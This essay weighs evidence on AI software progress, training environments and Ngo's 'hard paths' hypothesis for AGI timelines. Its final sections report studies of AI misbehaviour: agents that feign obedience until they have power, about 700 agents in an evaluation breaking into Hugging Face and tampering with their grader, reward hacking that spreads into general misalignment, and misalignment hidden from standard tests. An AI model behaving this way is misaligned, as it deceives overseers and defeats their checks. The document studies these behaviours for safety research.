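Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses at how AI companies measure algorithmic progress. Suppose a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. It estimates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so it reports that its algorithms have become about three times more efficient. Unless the company keeps the data the same in this comparison, any improvement in the data will count as an improvement in algorithms.

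Anson Ho of Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress", which he defines as needing less training computation for the same capability, whether through better algorithms or better data. His best guess is that the computation needed falls by a factor of about 10 each year, with a range from 2 to 50. At that rate, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would bring a millionfold gain, yet the two models' designs are not that different. Ho thinks most of the improvement comes from better data, and says Millidge has made the best argument for this. Millidge argued in 2025 that developers had moved from uncurated web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well.

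Ho's other explanation is that a few inventions become more valuable at larger scales. In one set of experiments, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A forecaster who measured only the total gain would mistake the effect of using one invention with much more computing for continuous invention. Ho isn't sure that the two explanations account for the whole gain, partly because some studies that tried to exclude synthetic data still found very rapid progress.

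Byrnes reached a similar view in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), where he counts data separately. He thinks that, apart from the Transformer itself, changes to the core learning algorithm have probably made training less than 10 times as efficient since 2018. As a check, he looked at nanochat, a recent program that trains a model as good as GPT-2 for about a 600th of the cost. His rough breakdown was

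6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (engineering optimisations) × 8 (better data) = 600.

These numbers are guesses, and Byrnes says he has no experience training language models. He gives data the largest share, although he argued in 2020 that GPT-3 was held back by its architecture and not its environment. But he still expects a future kind of AI that won't depend on training data for its capabilities.

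Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in models' capabilities over the past few years, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He was contrasting algorithmic progress with the total computation used to train a model, so the term could include better data and environments. He added that computing power was still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) points out that Anthropic hasn't disclosed which new algorithms its models use or how much each contributed. So although Kaplan seems to contradict Millidge, they may well be describing the same progress under different names.

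In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains that pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text and doesn't depend on the RL stage that follows. He compared OpenAI's published losses with the same models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
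|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but their scores differed by up to 22 points. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan attributes such gains to large-scale RL. This gap is probably the best public evidence from frontier models that what happens after pretraining matters a great deal. However, it doesn't isolate the effect of the environment, because RL brought more computation, better training algorithms and the practice of reasoning at length before answering, as well as new tasks and graders.

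### Two expectations from 2020

Ngo suggested in 2020 that training on language alone might plateau before models learned to reason. The table gives this some support, since GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the capabilities index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, a change that roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and RL. Developers seem to have got much of their models' reasoning by adding a second kind of environment to language training.

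But the models had already learned a lot from predicting text. RL can only strengthen what a model sometimes gets right, so it could not have improved a model that never reasoned successfully. Text prediction is also still improving. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI measures this loss on its own code, so part of the acceleration could come from more or better code in the training data.

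The second environment, mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, was also easier to find than the hard paths hypothesis suggests. Such problems were plentiful, and mathematics barely needs an environment. They did not require a realistic simulation, many competing agents, or a special kind of human feedback. This counts against the strongest version of Ngo's worry, that researchers would have the computing power but no idea what to do with it.

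Ngo also expected that an AI might need thousands or millions of example theories to learn scientific reasoning. By autumn 2026, models were doing more than repeating existing mathematics. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, without anyone first supplying a million rival theories of wave motion. In November, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was found with AI.

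Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because a program can check a proof quickly. A theory in biology has to be tested in experiments that may take years. Ngo may also have been roughly right about the number of examples, even if they were not theories. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, according to 机器之心, and a single environment for computer use can support hundreds of tasks. Models also learn from all the scientific papers and textbooks in their pretraining data. A model that reasons well after all this training could have learned a general skill from a small part of it, or could have needed nearly all of it.

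To tell these apart, outsiders would have to know what the models trained on and test them in fields the developers left out. The laboratories don't publish this information. Even when METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, got extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. That assessment was about how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but the same secrecy covers training. An outsider who sees a model do well at a new kind of task therefore can't rule out that somebody built a training environment for that task.

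## Consequences for timeline forecasts and safety research

Ngo concluded in 2020 that people should expect AGI later than they otherwise would, because he considered the hard paths hypothesis plausible and thought that selection effects weaken the evidence that human evolution provides against it. How much later they should expect it depends on how likely hard paths are and how much they would slow researchers down.

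### The inference as a forecast

Imagine a forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years under easy paths and a 15% chance under hard paths. She began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely. Then she reasoned that human intelligence was four times as likely to evolve if easy paths were common, so she lowered her probability for hard paths to 20%. Her forecast is

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 15% = 43%.

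Now she reads Ngo and accepts his point about selection effects, so she withdraws the evidence from evolution and goes back to 50% for hard paths:

0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 15% = 32.5%.

Her forecast fell because she now rejects evidence she had relied on. Being hard to refute doesn't in itself make a hypothesis more likely. Someone who never treated human evolution as evidence for easy paths has no such evidence to reject, and someone who accepts the self-indication assumption has little reason to reject it. GPT-3 was evidence in the other direction, and it made both Shah and Ngo think that the environment mattered less.

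The forecast depends as much on the 15% figure as on the weights. If researchers facing hard paths could find or build suitable environments within a few years, that figure might be 40% instead. The same change in weights would then lower the forecast only from 48% to 45%.

### Biological anchors

The best-known forecast based on computing power was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, known as "biological anchors". Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and its evolution to estimate the computation needed to train a transformative AI, meaning one that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much computation.

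Ngo used this report as a baseline. On AXRP in 2022, he recalled its median as about 2045 or 2050 and said he deferred to it to a significant extent. He argued that once neural networks use as much computation as brains, we need a specific reason to expect them to do much worse. The hard paths hypothesis would be such a reason. He also warned that people who see one plausible route to a technology often miss the obstacles, as they did with rockets and nuclear power. But he thought the historical examples of excessive optimism and pessimism roughly cancelled out.

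Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, called datasets and environments "one of the most compelling objections" to Cotra's report and thought the report would have been a lot stronger if it had said more about them. Computing power was still an important constraint when he wrote. He kept the report's estimates anyway, mainly because he expected developers to concentrate on data if computing power became plentiful and data became the main obstacle. They had several decades to do so, and they could draw on the internet, record researchers and contractors at work, and design products that collect data. He also thought that automating science and engineering might be enough to transform the world, and that digital records were especially suitable for learning those fields.

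Karnofsky also interpreted human evolution differently from Ngo. He thought our ancestors' environment was challenging mostly because they competed with other humans. Developers could probably recreate this challenge by making AIs compete, without copying details such as how people found food. If so, Ngo's long list of human peculiarities matters much less, though Karnofsky expected this approach to need a lot of computation.

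The laboratories' spending on training tasks shows he was right that effort would shift. But his argument is a better defence of a forecast centred on 2050 than of one centred on 2030, because a problem that takes eight years to solve would ruin the earlier forecast but hardly affect the later one.

### Whether the trend already includes better environments

By 2025 some people were making nearly the opposite argument to Ngo's, that laboratories had been doing RL with poor environments and progress would jump once they got good ones. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) that the trend already reflected better environments. He thought they had probably driven a substantial part of the progress since late 2024, and he expected them to continue doing so. He argued that a steady trend is the sum of many hard-won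 advances, each of which looks trend-breaking to the people working on it.

Greenblatt estimated how many training environments a serious effort could buy. He guessed that OpenAI would spend around $30 billion in 2025, so a twentieth of a large developer's budget could easily come to $1 billion. That would pay for 10 million environments at $100 each (about the cost of an hour of a decent engineer's time) or 100,000 at $10,000 each. He also estimated that the computation to train on one difficult software task would cost between $10 and $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. He thought it reasonable to spend a similar amount on making the environment.

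Greenblatt expected AIs to help more and more with building training environments, but saw no reason to expect a sudden jump. He guessed that a good new class of environments takes human engineers a few days, so to build one by itself, an AI would need to succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks of about 24 hours. He thought this was perhaps three years away.

His argument applies to delays as well as jumps. Laboratories already had to find and build environments during the years of recent progress, so forecasts that extrapolate from those years already reflect that work. Forecasters who expect hard paths to slow progress further need a reason to think this work will become harder, for example because the remaining skills are harder to grade. Cotra's forecast did not extrapolate recent progress in this way, so Ngo's objection applies to it more directly.

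### How 2026 compared with the trend

Progress in 2026 was faster than the older trend implied. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast made when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. The forecaster guessed 24 hours to allow for a recent acceleration, but soon found this was too low.

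Greenblatt also revised his forecast in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), raising his probability that AI research and development would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. He had expected progress to be a bit slower in 2026 than in 2025, but now expected it to be a good deal faster. In 2025 he had calculated that, if the trend continued, in about three years models would manage half of the easily checked software tasks that take a professional a month. Less than a year later he tentatively thought they had reached that level, at least on tasks that need few new ideas.

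This doesn't refute his claim about environments. He attributed the change to surprisingly strong models, impressive demonstrations, a large increase in training computation (probably mostly for pretraining), and better *scaffolding*, the software that organises a model's work. He also became more optimistic about what RL can achieve, but he didn't cite a sudden improvement in environments.

Greenblatt's observations also partly support Ngo. He estimated that time horizons were about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's tasks. He had expected a factor of about 4. He thought that models still had poor judgment in many fields, that judgment didn't transfer well between fields, and that outside the fields with heavy RL it improved mostly through pretraining. This is roughly what one would expect if RL mainly taught models to do what their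 environments reward. But part of the gap arises because, on a task that is easy to check, a model can write its own tests and keep correcting its mistakes as it works, whatever it trained on.

Even a temporary boost from RL would have lasting effects. *METR time horizons now 10x year* considers the possibility that time horizons doubled every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025 because of RL and will return to doubling every 7 months. Two years at the faster rate multiply the horizon by about 116, compared with about 11 at the slower rate. Models would therefore remain about ten times above the old trend, or two years ahead of it.

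### Bottlenecks and delays

Environments can therefore be a bottleneck without making AGI late. A bottleneck is whatever most limits progress at the moment, so there is always one. It makes AGI later than forecast only if the forecaster underestimated how hard it is to overcome.

People who agree that environments are scarce can still disagree about how much this will delay AGI. In an online discussion of the claim that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, one writer compared the laboratories' work to the expert systems of earlier decades, which encoded specialists' knowledge as rules. The writer took the need for so many handmade examples and environments as a sign that models still lack the core of general learning. The writer now expected AGI slightly later, because covering every human skill this way would be slow and extremely expensive.

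Another participant offered the opposite hypothesis, that laboratories' current process might automate most jobs within a decade or so even if no model ever learns as efficiently as a person. Laboratories find valuable skills that AIs lack, make environments for them, and add these to the next training run. Models also generalise somewhat to skills nobody trained, and they increasingly help to run the process. The participant wanted to know how much it would cost to train models for every major job as intensively as laboratories now train them for mathematics and coding, and whether models generalise further as their training becomes more varied. Good answers would do more to settle how long the delay will be than further argument about human evolution, but the second question is hard to answer while laboratories keep their training data secret.

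### Whether to publish ideas about environments

Ngo's 2020 argument was about when AGI would arrive, and its implications for safety came up in the comments. One commenter urged anyone with a useful insight into which environments produce general intelligence not to "shout it from the rooftops", because such knowledge would help people build AGI much more than it would help them make it safe. Spreading it would therefore make an unsafe AGI more likely to come first.

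Ngo thought this was sensible, but wanted a high threshold for staying silent, for four reasons. First, safety research depends more on good ideas than capabilities research does, because computing power drives much of the progress in capabilities and there are fewer safety researchers. Second, most of the AI researchers who listened to people like him and the commenter worked on safety. Third, too little safety work was tailored to specific paths to AGI. Fourth, secrecy is uncooperative and makes a bad impression. He would keep quiet about a trick that made it much easier to generate random environments, but he was willing to discuss the general importance of training many agents together.

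The first reason fits badly with the rest of his argument. If environments are the bottleneck, capabilities research depends heavily on good ideas about environments, and computing power alone won't replace them. The third is stronger, because nobody can make a path to AGI safer without discussing what the path is. The risk of publishing a general idea has probably fallen since 2020, because laboratories now pay specialists to design environments. Publishing a specific method that solves a problem they are stuck on could still be risky.

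### Safety work for a particular path

Ngo had already tried such work in *Multi-agent safety*, probably the piece he had in mind when he asked for more of it. He considered a path on which many agents compete and cooperate in a rich simulated world. The developers might, for example, reward them for gathering virtual food. To get more of it, the agents might work out the physics of their world, invent ways to communicate, or form coalitions. The developers want these abilities, but the reward does not specify them, and it gives the developers little control over what else the agents come to want.

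Ngo worried that brief training on real tasks afterwards would not remove such motives. For example, an agent that had learned to amass resources might then be trained as a chief executive, a role where it should not hoard them for itself. The agent could give up its old goal or infer that the best way to achieve that goal was to appear obedient until it had more power. Ngo thought the second more likely because it requires only one extra inference, while the first requires removing a goal that long training had reinforced.

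Ngo therefore proposed teaching obedience early, inside the simulation. Humans would give the agents instructions that often conflicted with what the agents already wanted, with large rewards for obeying. One commenter replied that the agents might obey only as a means to survive or gain resources, which would recreate the problem. Ngo agreed that this was a concern, but hoped that starting perhaps 20% of the way through training, rather than 99%, would help. Another commenter pointed out that agents rewarded for jumping on command might learn to jump off cliffs. The same commenter added that if the population obeyed a voice from the sky, an agent could benefit by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food".

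In *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, a follow-up from January 2021, Ngo called multi-agent training one of the most dangerous ways to build AGI. Competition with other people may have given humans much of their capacity for deception and their desire for power. An AI that only learns to answer questions might be safer.

Developers mostly took a different path, from language models to RL on graded tasks, so Ngo's proposal doesn't apply directly. Groups of agents have still become a safety problem. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) recounts an OpenAI evaluation in summer 2026 in which about 1,200 agents had separate cybersecurity tasks. The agents turned a shared software registry into a message board, and about 700 took part in breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face. Much of their activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system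 that graded them. Other agents refused or showed restraint. The incident doesn't show which part of the agents' training led to this behaviour.

### Does alignment depend on the environment or the model?

One commenter on Ngo's 2020 argument asked how much an emerging AGI's alignment would depend on its environment and how much on the model. Another asked whether Ngo's claim was really about friendly AGI, since nobody had an environment in which the highest score required good intentions.

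In November 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment in which models learned to cheat on coding tests in RL environments of the kind it uses to train its products. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) write in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* that this reward hacking made the models misaligned more generally, both in safety evaluations and in realistic tasks. Flaws in an environment can therefore affect a model's conduct far outside it. Eshuijs and colleagues note that the study used closed models and gave limited details of their training, so others can't easily reproduce it or tell how far it applies to other models.

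Their own experiment varied both the model and the environment. They trained 11 open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to please simulated users. Half the users gave higher scores for answers that encouraged harmful behaviour or flattered their politics. In an environment where the model acted as a therapist, larger models exploited these users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harmful exploitation. In a similar environment where it acted as a general-purpose chatbot, larger models exploited them more, with a correlation of +0.81. The reversal came partly from the model's role and partly from whether the prompt stated that a user was vulnerable or the model had to infer from the user's style that they wanted approval.

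The model's earlier training also mattered. In the therapy environment, chat models of about 7 billion parameters showed little or no exploitation, but two models of that size without safety training became as exploitative as the smallest chat models. Safety training can make harmful answers too rare for this kind of RL to reinforce. It is unclear whether any of this holds for real users or much larger models.

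Two other studies suggest that developers can't rely on the design of the RL environment alone to prevent reward hacking. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026), models learned to cheat when as little as 1% of the data in an earlier training stage consisted of examples of cheating. RL then amplified the cheating and spread it to other kinds of task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in small, simple worlds and found that RL did not correct their reward hacking. It concludes that the problem comes from capable models optimising an imperfect measure of what people want, not from particular training choices.

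Brennan and colleagues studied whether later training can repair the damage, using a mathematical model where agents choose between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct, and only those that choose the rewarded action are copied. If the environment rewards the task 80% of the time and conduct 20%, a population grows fastest in the long run when 80% of its members choose the task. If all of them do, the population dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. But if the environment only ever rewards the task, the population grows fastest when every member always chooses it. Agents that learn from experience can acquire good conduct in one environment and lose it in the next, though they lose it more slowly if they have had more experience of the first. The model is far simpler than any laboratory's training, but it suggests that the order of environments matters as well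 as their content.

Anthropic found that more varied safety training helped. So did *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that the cheating is allowed, so that it doesn't learn to see itself as badly behaved. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that such remedies can hide misalignment from standard tests. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary conversations and program code with security flaws. Even when 90% of the mixture was flawed code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when the prompt asked for answers in a format resembling code, a model trained with only 20% flawed code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Inoculation prompting left a similar weakness, although it was smaller when the models learned from their own outputs or from examples that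 included reasoning. These experiments trained models to imitate examples rather than with RL, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in Anthropic's training.

Researchers have good reason to study environments and graders whether or not hard paths are common, because flawed ones can make a model behave badly. The hard paths hypothesis is a poor reason to put off safety work, because even after accepting Ngo's argument, the imagined forecaster gives AGI nearly a one-in-three chance of arriving within ten years. Researchers also cannot conclude from clean results on standard tests that a model's training did no harm. Dubiński and colleagues knew to ask for answers that looked like code because they had chosen the training data, but people outside the laboratories would have to guess what to ask.
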